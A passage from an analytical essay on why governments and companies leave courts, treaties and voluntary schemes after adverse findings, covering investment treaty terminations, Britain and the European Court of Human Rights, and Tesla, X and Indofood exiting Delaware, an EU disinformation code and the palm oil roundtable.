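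Terminations have nevertheless become much more common. UNCTAD (2025) counts 592 investment agreements that governments have ended. Between 2015 and 2024, they ended 338 without replacing them and replaced only 41. These totals are a poor measure of anger at arbitrators because more than a hundred of the terminated treaties were between EU members. In 2020, 23 EU members agreed to end such treaties because the EU's highest court had found arbitration under them incompatible with EU law. They also cancelled the treaties' sunset clauses, which governments can do when both sides want to end a treaty.

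India is the best-documented case of a defeat that led to terminations. White Industries, an Australian mining company, had won about 4 million Australian dollars from the state-owned company Coal India in a commercial arbitration in 2002. Indian courts then spent more than nine years without deciding whether it could collect. In November 2011 a tribunal held that this delay violated India's treaty with Australia. The treaty did not actually promise investors an effective way to enforce their rights, but it did promise treatment as good as India gave investors from any other country, and India's treaty with Kuwait contained the missing promise. (Próspera makes a similar argument, also with a Kuwaiti treaty, to claim 50 years of legal stability.)

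The sum was trivial for India, but the award was its first known loss under an investment treaty, and it showed that a slow court case could become an international claim. Much larger disputes followed within months, after the Supreme Court cancelled 122 telecom licences and the government taxed Vodafone retroactively. India reviewed its treaties and, at the end of 2015, adopted a new model under which investors must generally spend five years in the Indian courts before going to arbitration. In 2016 it sent termination notices to 58 countries. Because the award and the larger claims came so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the change in policy. India did not withdraw from ICSID because it was never a member.

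South Africa and Indonesia suggest that a government need not lose a case before it withdraws from its investment treaties. Italian investors sued South Africa over rules that required mining companies to sell shares to black South Africans, then abandoned the case in 2010, and the arbitrators ordered them to pay part of the government's costs. South Africa still began ending its treaties in 2012. Indonesia began ending its own in 2014, while a British mining company was claiming more than $1 billion from it, and won that case in 2016. Being sued was enough to alarm both governments, as Poulsen and Aisbett would predict.

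### Is the system unfair to states?

Critics say governments are right to leave because the system unfairly favours investors. Normally only investors can start a case, so the best a government can hope for is to pay only its own lawyers. Peru spent almost $7 million defeating a claim by the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, and by 2013 Ecuador had spent $155 million on defence and arbitration costs. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026) includes an estimate that fossil fuel and mining companies alone have won over $100 billion. The threat of a case can be enough to change a government's policy. Müller and Ghiotto report that in 2016 Colombia dropped a plan to break the Swiss company Novartis's monopoly on a leukaemia drug after the company threatened to sue.

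They also object to the arbitrators, who are private lawyers rather than permanent judges. In cases against Latin American and Caribbean states, the busiest tenth of arbitrators sat on 43% of the tribunals whose members are known.

Defenders of the system reply that states win about as often as they lose. IISD's *Record ICSID Caseload and Trends in FY2025* (2026) reports that 51% of concluded ICSID arbitrations ended with no damages. Müller and Ghiotto's own data for Latin America and the Caribbean are similar: investors won 105 of the 211 cases that tribunals decided. Müller and Ghiotto say that almost two thirds of resolved cases favoured the investor, but they count all 58 settlements as victories for investors, including Bechtel's for 30 cents. Governments also choose arbitrators from the same small group as investors do, and have their own favourites in it. ICSID adds that membership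 is voluntary and free, and that a state faces arbitration there only if it has consented in writing.

Neither side can prove much from the win rate. Governments tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, and investors can file weak claims in the hope of a settlement, so the remaining cases could split evenly whether arbitrators are biased or fair. The critics have stronger evidence about what states get in return. A 2020 review of earlier studies by Josef Brada and colleagues, cited by the Bretton Woods Project, found that investment agreements had an effect on foreign investment "so small as to be considered zero". If that is right, B, the benefit a government gives up by ending its treaties, is much smaller than Lasso and Asfura supposed when they rejoined ICSID. But that finding is an average across many countries, and it doesn't measure how much a government that has just frightened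 its investors would gain by visibly changing course.

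## Britain and the European Court of Human Rights

In October 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not deny the vote to every convicted prisoner. For the next twelve years British governments, supported by the House of Commons, refused to change the law, but Britain did not leave the court. Argentina similarly stayed in ICSID while delaying payment of the awards against it.

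The Court, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. People who have failed in the national courts can sue a member state there, and the judgments are binding. Since 1998 every member has had to accept these lawsuits, so a government cannot withdraw only its consent to them, as Rwanda and Tanzania did at the African Court. To avoid them, it must leave the whole Convention, on six months' notice. Greece's military rulers did so in 1969, when they faced suspension over torture and other abuses, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after they fell.

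### Twelve years of refusal

John Hirst was serving a life sentence for manslaughter when he challenged Britain's ban on prisoners voting. In *Hirst v. the UK* (2005), the Court held by 12 votes to 5 that the ban violated the right to free elections. The majority objected that the ban, which covered some 48,000 other prisoners, applied automatically, whatever the crime or the length of the sentence. The judges left it to Britain to decide which prisoners should vote. They awarded Hirst legal costs but no damages.

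The Labour government held two consultations but passed no law. The ban on prisoners voting was still in place at the general election of May 2010, and the charity Unlock complained about this to the Council of Europe in *Hirst v UK (No. 2) Judgement* (2010). David Cameron, the Conservative who then became prime minister, said the idea of prisoners voting made him "physically ill". On 10 February 2011, MPs voted by 234 to 22 for a motion supporting the ban. One of its two sponsors was Jack Straw, who had been responsible for responding to the ruling when he was Labour's justice secretary. The vote was not binding and ministers abstained, but it suggested that any bill to comply with the ruling would fail. In November 2012 the government published a draft bill with three options, listed in a timeline from the LSE: bar prisoners serving four years or more, bar those serving more than six months,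 or keep barring all of them. It never brought a final bill to a vote.

The Committee of Ministers, through which member governments supervise compliance, cannot fine a state. According to *Prisoners' Voting Rights* (Adams, 2019), the Court kept repeating its ruling in new cases, and in 2015 the committee passed a resolution expressing concern. But the Court awarded no compensation in those cases either, although more than a thousand prisoners had sued. In a 2013 memorandum quoted by the Scottish Parliament (2017), the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner warned that a state's only alternative to obeying was "leaving the system itself".

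On 2 November 2017 the justice secretary, David Lidington, proposed "administrative changes" that would keep the voting ban for prisoners in custody (Parallel Parliament, 2017). Prisoners on temporary release would be able to vote, and judges would tell offenders at sentencing that they were losing the right. Lidington expected the change for temporary release to affect up to a hundred people at a time, or about one for every 480 prisoners covered by the ban in 2005. Although Britain could not negotiate the verdict with the judges, it could negotiate with other governments over what counted as obeying it. The UK Government had discussed the package with other members beforehand, and told the committee it would carry it out once they endorsed it. *Prisoner voting in the United Kingdom* (Jones, 2022) reports that the committee formally accepted the compromise in 2018 and closed the case.

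### The Rwanda flight

In 2022 Boris Johnson's government planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and let those it accepted stay there. British judges refused to stop the first flight. On 14 June, hours before departure, the European Court of Human Rights ordered Britain not to remove one Iraqi passenger until the British courts had finished reviewing the policy. The other passengers' lawyers then got their clients taken off the flight too, and the plane did not leave.

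This was an interim order, which preserves the situation while a case continues, and it did not find Britain at fault. But it was more politically damaging than the Hirst ruling because it immediately blocked a policy the government cared about. Ministers obeyed it but began talking about leaving the Convention, and in 2024 Parliament gave them the power to decide whether to comply with such orders in Rwanda cases.

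Leaving the court might not have saved the Rwanda policy. In November 2023 Britain's Supreme Court unanimously held the policy unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The judges noted that other treaties and British statutes also prohibited such returns. In the rule a × L > B + R, the share of the expected loss that exit would have removed (a) was therefore smaller than politicians implied in their speeches. Labour cancelled the plan after winning the July 2024 election.

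### The parties in late 2026

Britain is still a member, and its Labour government intends to stay. The Northern Ireland secretary, Chris Bryant, promised his party in September that "we will not dump" the Convention (Self 2026, *Chris Bryant*). Both main parties to Labour's right want to leave. Reform UK, the anti-immigration party led by Nigel Farage, adopted this position first, and the Conservatives followed in October 2025 under Kemi Badenoch.

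On 17 November 2026 PoliticsHome reported that Conservative MPs were being asked to sign a pledge to support leaving the ECHR (*Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR*, 2026). Ten days later Badenoch announced that nobody, including sitting MPs, could stand as a Conservative candidate without signing a "covenant" (Self (2026), *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*). The Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant* commits signatories to vote for "total rapid withdrawal" and requires them to accept that renegotiating the Convention would not achieve the party's aims in a reasonable time, if at all.

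The next general election is due by August 2029. Lawless (2026) reports in *UK Conservative leader says the party is reviving* that polls consistently put the Conservatives behind both Labour and Reform UK. Badenoch has ruled out a pact with Reform.

### Why Britain stayed

The simplest explanation for the prisoner-voting case is that disobedience had almost no consequences. The Court awarded no damages, the committee could only express concern, and the other governments eventually accepted a very small change. L, the expected loss from future findings, was close to zero on this issue, so leaving would have avoided little. Cameron could tell voters that he was defying Strasbourg without giving up any benefit of membership. This explanation is weaker for migration, where the 2022 order had an immediate practical effect.

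Divisions among and within the governing parties probably mattered more in those later years. From 2010 to 2015 the Conservatives governed with the Liberal Democrats, who supported the Convention. In April 2016 Theresa May called for leaving it, but she dropped the idea two months later when she ran for prime minister, saying that Parliament had no majority for it. Johnson did not propose to leave even after winning a majority of 80 seats in 2019. Ministers in the last Conservative government, led by Rishi Sunak, disagreed about whether to leave. Badenoch's covenant is meant to remove internal opposition before an election, which is good evidence that such opposition had been a serious obstacle.

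The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland, makes leaving the Convention more damaging. The British government promised in the agreement to make the Convention part of Northern Ireland's law and to let people there enforce it in the courts. Bryant treats leaving the Convention as abandoning the agreement. Supporters of leaving reply that Britain could keep the same rights in domestic law, since the text does not expressly require it to remain under the Strasbourg court. But the promise was part of a settlement with Ireland and with parties that distrusted the British state, and replacing an outside court with a statute that Parliament can repeal would change what they were promised. The agreement was in force throughout the period, so it may help explain why earlier governments held back. Two parties have still committed themselves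 to leaving. Much of the damage would fall on Northern Ireland, where the Conservatives won no seats in 2024.

Britain and the EU concluded their trade agreement only in December 2020, so it cannot explain Britain's behaviour over Hirst. It does add to B, the benefits lost by leaving. If Britain denounced the Convention, the EU could end the agreement's provisions on police cooperation and extradition as soon as the denunciation took effect. The trade provisions have no equivalent clause, so whether Britain lost them would depend on how far the EU wished to retaliate.

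Britain and the EU are now adding to these ties. *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations* (Peers, 2026) describes new treaties on food standards and carbon trading, under which Britain will follow changes in EU law. The food treaty has its own exit penalty, according to Euronews' *UK-EU food deal carries exit penalty, legal text shows* (2026). A future government may inherit more agreements that a quarrel with the EU could endanger. Badenoch has already said she would reverse any EU deal that prevented Britain from leaving the Convention. A prime minister who wanted to leave and had a united party would be the first to seriously test the two treaty links.

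The Court rules against Britain only a handful of times a year, but public opinion about it also depends on press coverage. *The European Convention on Human Rights and Immigration Control in the UK* (Adelmant, Donald and Çalı, 2025) reviewed 379 media reports that mentioned the Convention in the first half of 2025. More than three quarters were about immigration control, and many misdescribed the law. For example, newspapers widely reported that a foreign offender had avoided deportation because his son disliked foreign chicken nuggets. That was not why the first tribunal had ruled for him, and a higher one had already overturned the decision. Such reporting can make voters' estimate of L much larger than the government's actual losses.

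Critics of the Court have a better argument than one would think from the number of defeats. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court's case law, points out that national authorities and courts apply the Court's older rulings every day. A judgment from more than a decade ago can therefore still restrict a government that has not lost in Strasbourg for years.

### Does the Court give way under pressure?

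Stiansen and Voeten (2020), in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, tested whether the Court rules more gently on established democracies that criticise it. They theorise that the Court relies on these governments' support and can accommodate them with less harm to its reputation than accommodating autocrats would cause. They assembled rulings up to 2019 and coded the positions governments had taken at conferences on reforming the Court. They matched comparable cases and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the Court's treatment of critics with the change in its treatment of other governments.

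For example, suppose the Court at first finds violations in 60% of cases against both states that criticise it and other states, and later in 45% of cases against the critics and 55% of cases against the others. The five-point fall common to both groups might come from better national courts or weaker complaints, so the method attributes only the critics' extra ten-point fall to their criticism.

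Stiansen and Voeten found strong evidence that governments that criticised the Court received fewer violation judgments. They also found that some governments had recently appointed more deferential judges. They conclude that criticism can change a court even when nobody threatens to leave. Their design cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, a government that starts criticising the Court might also start settling its weakest cases, which would reduce its defeats without any change in the judges' behaviour.

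Helfer and Voeten (2022) describe their study of minority opinions in the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest panel, between 1998 and 2018. They found that dissents accusing the majority of quietly abandoning an earlier ruling to favour a government had become more common. Dissenters have lost the argument and may exaggerate, so the trend is better evidence of disagreement within the Court than of how much its law has changed.

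The Court retreated modestly on prisoner voting. In a 2010 case against Austria, a smaller panel had required a judge to decide whether each prisoner should lose the vote. In May 2012, fifteen months after the vote in the Commons, the Grand Chamber dropped that requirement and upheld an Italian ban for people sentenced to three years or more. Britain had intervened to argue that Hirst was wrong. The judges refused to overturn Hirst, but they made it easier to satisfy. After British ministers complained that an anonymous judge had stopped the Rwanda flight, the Court also began naming the judges who issue interim orders.

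On 15 May 2026 all 46 members, including Britain, adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital. It is not legally binding, but Jha (2026) argues in *Soft Words, Hard Borders* that governments wrote it to steer how judges interpret refugees' rights. Earlier declarations had dealt with procedure, as BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* notes. The declaration also reaffirms that members must obey judgments unconditionally, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights*. It gives Labour a way to answer voters' complaints about the Court without Britain leaving it.

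### Keeping members by asking less

A court can make leaving less attractive to its members by ruling against them less often or accepting less in compliance, but it then gives less protection to the people it exists to serve. In Britain, for example, nearly all convicted prisoners in custody still cannot vote.

Whether a milder ruling is worthwhile depends on how many members would leave over a strict one. Suppose that a strict ruling does 10 units of good in each member state that stays, and a mild one does 8. If all 46 members stay, the mild ruling does 368 units of good. The strict ruling does more if nine members leave (37 × 10 = 370) and less if ten do (36 × 10 = 360). The example understates the harm of an exit, because people in a country that leaves also lose the Court's protection on every other subject. But it also leaves out the risk that other members may demand the same concession.

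Russia used Britain's example in this way. In 2013 the Court ruled against Russia's ban on prisoner voting, and Verfassungsblog (2017) suggests that British resistance was one reason Russia did not comply. Russia went much further than Britain. It failed to carry out many judgments, including an award of almost €1.9 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and in 2015 it passed a law letting its Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. The Council of Europe tolerated this for years, then expelled Russia on 16 March 2022 for invading Ukraine. Russia, facing expulsion, had announced the day before that it would leave. It ceased to be a party to the Convention six months after its expulsion, with more than 17,000 cases against it still pending.

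## Three companies that left: Tesla, X and Indofood

Leaving is usually simpler for a company than leaving the Strasbourg court would be for Britain. The carmaker Tesla moved its incorporation from one American state to another after a shareholder vote. Without needing anyone's permission, the social network Twitter, now called X, left a European code on disinformation, and the Indonesian food company Indofood left a certification scheme for palm oil.

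| Company | Finding | Exit | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 30 January 2024: court cancels the chief executive's pay plan | 13 June 2024 | 135 |
| Twitter (X) | 9 February 2023: European Commission criticises its report | 26 May 2023 | 106 |
| Indofood | 2 November 2018: panel upholds labour complaints | 17 January 2019 | 76 |

Tesla looks the slowest only because it had to hold a vote. Its chief executive announced the plan to leave within two days.

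### The Tesla pay case

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs disputes between its directors and its shareholders. More than half of listed companies choose Delaware, where a specialist court, the Court of Chancery, hears these cases without a jury.

In 2018 Tesla's board offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, stock options in twelve instalments, each for 1% of the company. He would earn an instalment whenever Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a target for revenue or profit. The whole plan could be worth $55.8 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages.

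Judges normally leave executive pay to the board. But in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, found that Musk had controlled the decision on his own pay, although he owned only 21.9% of the shares. The directors therefore had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. They failed, and McCormick cancelled the entire pay plan. The chairman of the pay committee had known Musk for 15 years, and the company lawyer who went between the two sides had once handled Musk's divorce. The chairman testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Shareholders had approved the plan, but Tesla had told them that directors with close ties to Musk were independent.

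On 1 February, Musk wrote on X that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its incorporation to Texas, where it already had its headquarters. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) recounts what followed. The board asked two directors to study the move, but one stepped down over doubts about his independence. The other finished the work alone, recommended the move and proposed that shareholders vote again on the cancelled pay plan. Shareholders approved both on 13 June.

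Tornetta filed four emergency motions because he feared that Tesla would use the move to evade the judgment. Tesla assured the court that all earlier liabilities would stand and that the same law would govern them, and McCormick denied the motions on that basis. The case therefore continued after the move, much as a state's existing obligations continue after it leaves a treaty. In December 2024 McCormick ruled that the second shareholder vote did not justify reversing her decision. She wrote that no Delaware court had ever let defendants overturn a verdict with a shareholder vote held after the trial. She also awarded Tornetta's lawyers $345 million.

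On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay plan. The justices reasoned that a court can cancel a contract only if it can put everyone back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The rise in the value of his existing shares did not make up for this, because Tesla had not offered it as payment for that work. Tornetta had abandoned his requests for other remedies, so he received $1. His lawyers' fee fell to four times their normal charges, a total Tesla had put at $54.5 million. The justices did not decide whether Musk and the directors were at fault, because they had "varying views" on the question.

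Musk recovered options worth well over $100 billion through an ordinary appeal in the state that Tesla had left. The opinion relies on conventional law about remedies and gives no sign that the judges gave way under pressure, though a single case cannot rule this out. Some scholars think the Strasbourg court has given way under pressure.

Leaving did far more to protect Tesla's directors against future lawsuits. In May 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to bar derivative suits by shareholders who hold less than 3% of the shares, alone or together. Tesla adopted the limit within days, when 3% of the company was worth more than $30 billion. That November its shareholders approved a new pay plan for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion. Tornetta had challenged the old plan with nine shares, but an investor with so few could not bring the same kind of suit alone against the new one.

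Tesla's exit therefore removed almost none of the expected loss from the existing case but almost all of it from later ones, so in the rule a × L > B + R, a was close to 0 for the first and close to 1 for the rest. The company gave up little (B), mainly access to Delaware's experienced judges and large body of precedent. Small shareholders lost most of their power to sue. Musk and the directors, who gained from the move, had also proposed it, although holders of 63% of the shares agreed to it.

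### How Delaware responded

Companies pay Delaware an annual fee to be incorporated there. These fees have brought in more than $1 billion a year, over 20% of the state's tax revenue, according to Newsio (2025).

On 31 January 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was thinking of leaving Delaware too. Governor Matt Meyer met Meta's lawyers the next day and its executives the day after that. Emails that CNBC obtained through an open-records request revealed the meetings, according to Baker, a Delaware journalist. Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square had also publicly discussed moving, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*.

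About two weeks later Bryan Townsend, the state Senate majority leader, introduced a bill known as SB 21. The state's bar association usually oversees changes to company law, but Reuters' *Delaware bill would limit investor lawsuits* reports that the association did not draft SB 21. The Senate passed the bill without opposition, the House passed it 32 to 7, and Meyer signed it in March.

SB 21 made it much harder to win a case about a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder. Previously, the directors could avoid a full review of the deal's fairness only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now one of these approvals is enough for most deals. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that an approved deal cannot lead to damages against directors, officers or controlling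 shareholders, or to an order undoing it. SB 21 also requires a shareholder to have at least a third of the votes to count as controlling, and Musk, with 21.9%, would have fallen below that threshold.

Townsend said the bill would not change the Musk case, which was then on appeal. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the law does apply to other past deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway, sued after that date over the company's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. He argued that legislators had unconstitutionally eliminated existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument in February 2026.

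Companies that stayed in Delaware therefore got part of what Tesla had moved to Texas to obtain. Even Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, describes the law as a response to concern that companies might relocate. Without CNBC's request, the governor's meetings with Meta would have been an example of the unrecorded threats that Helfer warned about. Meta had not moved by July 2026.

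### How many companies moved

Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware, mostly for Nevada or Texas, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. Five or six moved to Delaware. The main stock exchanges list 3,579 American companies of that size. If about half of them are incorporated in Delaware, fewer than 2% of that half left in those two and a half years.

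A large listed company pays Delaware at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax, so 33 departures directly cost the state no more than about $8 million a year, less than 1% of that revenue. Legislators were responding to the risk that many more companies would leave.

Other figures also suggest the exodus is small. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, counted all new companies, most of them small and private, and found that 2025 was one of Delaware's best years. The state's share of large companies going public rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026. But SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026 as a Texas company valued at $1.77 trillion. Weighted by value, Delaware's share of the new listings was only 7%.

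Delaware made its law friendlier to directors in March 2025, but the change did not visibly slow the departures. Spotlight Delaware quotes Townsend predicting that it would "dramatically stem the tide". Analysis Group's successive counts imply that 16 large companies left in the eighteen months to June 2025, five in the next six months and twelve in the six months after that. Perhaps more would have left without the reform, and some that did leave had probably begun planning before it passed.

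Companies with a dominant owner were the most likely to leave Delaware. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit*, ten of the first 16 companies to leave had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. This is consistent with a fear of lawsuits, because Delaware judges examine deals most closely in the kinds of cases these companies face. By the same one-third threshold, six of the twelve companies that left in early 2026 had a controlling shareholder. One was Dell, whose founder held 78% of the votes.

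None of these counts shows whether the companies had themselves lost in the Court of Chancery. Many companies were presumably reacting to Tesla's defeat. If so, they learned from another party's loss, which the governments that Poulsen and Aisbett studied seldom did. Company directors have lawyers who are paid to follow other companies' cases, and the Musk ruling was unusually well publicised.

### Competition between jurisdictions

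Texas and Nevada want the business that Delaware is losing. Texas opened a specialist business court in September 2024, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes, and strengthened its legal protections for directors the following year. According to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*, the states that attract companies from Delaware define directors' duties more clearly in statute and make directors less likely to be held personally liable.

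American law professors have argued about this competition for half a century. William Cary, a former head of the federal securities regulator, wrote in 1974 that states were in a race to the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, a state that wants incorporation fees will weaken shareholders' rights. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Its managers would then have more trouble raising money and be more likely to lose their jobs in a takeover, so they would have reason to choose a state with sound law.

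Winter's argument is weakest for a company with a controlling shareholder, who cannot lose a takeover fight and can often approve a move alone. Samsara and Coinbase moved by written consent, without holding a meeting. Dispersed shareholders sometimes resist. FirstCash, a chain of pawnshops, moved to Texas with only 54% support, and shareholders of the aircraft company Archer Aviation rejected a move in June 2026, with just 31% in favor. But dispersed shareholders may also vote for a move because they think lawsuits mostly enrich lawyers, and the $345 million fee in the Tesla case may have strengthened that view.

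A government that leaves the African Court does not usually sign up with a rival court that promises to go easier on it. For a company leaving Delaware, a rival is waiting and gains revenue from its arrival. Delaware's legislators therefore had a financial reason to soften the law for companies that were still there, which the members of a human rights treaty do not have. (Auditors, whose clients choose and pay them, are in a similar position.)

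### X and the disinformation code

Twitter was one of more than 30 signatories of the EU's strengthened June 2022 code of practice on disinformation. The code was voluntary. Signatories promised, for example, to keep advertising money away from false stories, work with fact-checkers and publish regular progress reports.

The first reports came out on 9 February 2023, a little over three months after Musk bought Twitter. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said Twitter's report was short of data and contained nothing about its work with fact-checkers. This was public criticism, not a ruling, and could not lead to a penalty. On 26 May Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, announced that Twitter had left the code, adding, "You can run but you can't hide."

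He was referring to the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission had listed Twitter as one of these platforms a month before the company left the code, and the duties began that August. The Commission may also treat a platform's unexplained refusal to take part in a code as a point against it when deciding whether it has broken the law.

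By leaving, Twitter avoided writing more reports and hearing more criticism of them. The expected loss from staying (L) was small, because the code carried no fines and leaving could not reduce the company's exposure to the act. By leaving, the company lost at most some goodwill in Brussels and a convenient way to show that it was managing its risks. With so little at stake, Musk's objections to content moderation explain the exit better than any calculation about penalties. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all stayed in the code, though Google said in January 2025 that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking.

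*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches. X sold the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, which made impersonation and fraud easier. Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and incomplete. It also obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. Outside researchers need the archive and the data to study disinformation, so the decision legally required some of the openness that Twitter had stopped offering voluntarily.

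X then complied in part while fighting the decision. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the measures X had proposed to end the infringements and called them an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in that case. The Commission answered that it had a solid case and was ready to defend it in court.

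A second investigation concerns Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. Writing on 3 December 2026, three and a half years after Twitter left the code, she still saw the investigation as a test of the act. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the act here, where hardly anyone defends the content, it is unlikely to enforce it against more disputed material.

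X could escape the act only by closing its service in the EU, where it has reported around 100 million monthly users. When a news site reported in October 2023 that Musk was considering this, he denied it. Musk left a mechanism whose only penalty was embarrassment but stayed under the act, which carries fines, because leaving it would have meant losing a large part of his market.

### Indofood and the palm oil roundtable

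The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies plantations that follow its rules on forests, land and labour. Its members include growers, traders, consumer brands, banks and campaign groups, and many Western brands have promised to buy certified oil. Indofood is Indonesia's largest food company, and Just Food describes its plantation business as the fourth-largest palm oil producer in the RSPO.

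In 2016 the Indonesian labour group OPPUK and two American organisations complained to the RSPO about child labour, unpaid work and unsafe conditions on plantations run by Lonsum, an Indofood subsidiary. Independent investigators visited in June 2018 and confirmed almost all the allegations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Company under fire withdrawing RSPO membership* (2019). That November the RSPO's complaints panel upheld the complaint. OFI Magazine's *Indofood withdraws from RSPO* reports 20 violations of the RSPO's standard and ten of Indonesian labour law.

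The panel gave Lonsum 30 days to produce a plan with clear milestones for fixing the violations. Lonsum missed the deadline, and on 15 January 2019 the RSPO sent a warning. Two days later Lonsum wrote that it was withdrawing. The RSPO's chief executive had to ask whether it meant to give up only its certificates or its membership as well, according to a timeline by Musim Mas, a palm oil trader. Later that year the RSPO expelled Lonsum's parent company for failing to fix the violations, so Indofood had left shortly before it would probably have been forced out.

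Lonsum complained of "unexplained inconsistencies" in the decision and an "unrealistic timeline". BakeryandSnacks' *PepsiCo responds with 'disappointment' at Indofood's withdrawal from RSPO* (2019) reports that Lonsum also said 23 audits since 2016 had found nothing material to support the allegations. Those audits are weak evidence because the auditors were not independent. Growers hire and pay the firms that audit them for certification, and plantation workers may not speak freely to visitors their employer has invited.

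Important buyers had stopped buying from Indofood before the ruling. Musim Mas made its last purchase in August 2018, while the panel was still considering the investigators' report. PepsiCo, which made snacks with Indofood in a joint venture, said it had decided "some time ago" to stop taking the company's palm oil. Nestlé also cut ties with Indofood. In Eco-Business' *Major brands break ties with Indonesian palm oil giant*, the head of the plantation business responded that the RSPO's audits had led to some corrections but "we haven't been sanctioned", so the split came before the November ruling.

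Lenders reacted less uniformly. Citigroup had stopped lending to the plantation business earlier in 2018. Three large Japanese banks, Sumitomo Mitsui, Mizuho and MUFG, were still financing Indofood when the panel ruled. Rainforest Action Network, one of the groups behind the complaint, urged them to stop. After Indofood left, the group complained in *PepsiCo, Wilmar, and Banks remain connected, must terminate partnerships, NGOs say* that banks and joint-venture partners were still doing business with the company.

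By leaving, Indofood lost the right to sell its oil as certified and any realistic chance of winning those buyers back soon. It would have lost more a year earlier, when they were still customers. Indofood also turns much of its palm oil into cooking oil and other products for Indonesians, who rarely ask for an RSPO certificate. Leaving also meant it didn't have to correct the violations under the panel's supervision. The breaches of labour law remained illegal, but the workers now had to rely on Indonesian officials to act on them.

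IOI, a Malaysian palm oil company, faced a similar decision and stayed. In 2016 the RSPO suspended its certificates over forest clearance in Indonesian Borneo. Unilever, Kellogg and other large customers stopped buying, and IOI sued the RSPO in Switzerland. It dropped the lawsuit within about a month, and the RSPO lifted the suspension that August after IOI submitted a plan. IOI sold far more of its oil to multinational brands than Indofood did, and those brands would return if it recovered its certificates. B, the benefit of remaining a member, was therefore much larger for IOI than for Indofood, though the RSPO had found against both.

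### Who leaves the UN Global Compact

The one large study of which companies leave a voluntary scheme covers the UN Global Compact, whose members commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. In *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), Andreas Rasche and his co-authors analysed all 15,853 businesses that took part between 2000 and 2015, including those the Compact had delisted.

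Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) had also found this, along with large differences between countries. Rasche and his co-authors found that firms were less likely to leave if their country had a local network of participants, and that early joiners left less often than late joiners. But the 2018 conference draft, *What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?*, had reported the opposite from a sample of the same size, so the result about early joiners deserves less confidence than the others.

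The Compact removes companies that fail to report on their progress, so these departures should not be read as protests. *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* (Rasche, 2015) reports that it expelled 130 firms for this reason in October 2015 and gained only 116. A small firm may have nobody to write the report, or may see no benefit in writing it, whereas a listed company has staff for the purpose and investors who might notice its removal.

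Tesla, Twitter and Indofood each left soon after a body had criticised the company or ruled against its leaders, although the study found that large companies like these were the least likely to leave. The study cannot show how common such departures are, because the Compact makes no findings on whether its members keep their promises.

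## Companies that replace their auditors after a bad report

Every year an outside auditor publishes an opinion on each listed company's accounts, and the company then keeps the auditor or hires another. Because thousands of companies make this choice, researchers can compare those that switched with those that kept their auditor, which is hardly possible for a court with a few dozen member states.

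### How an audit works

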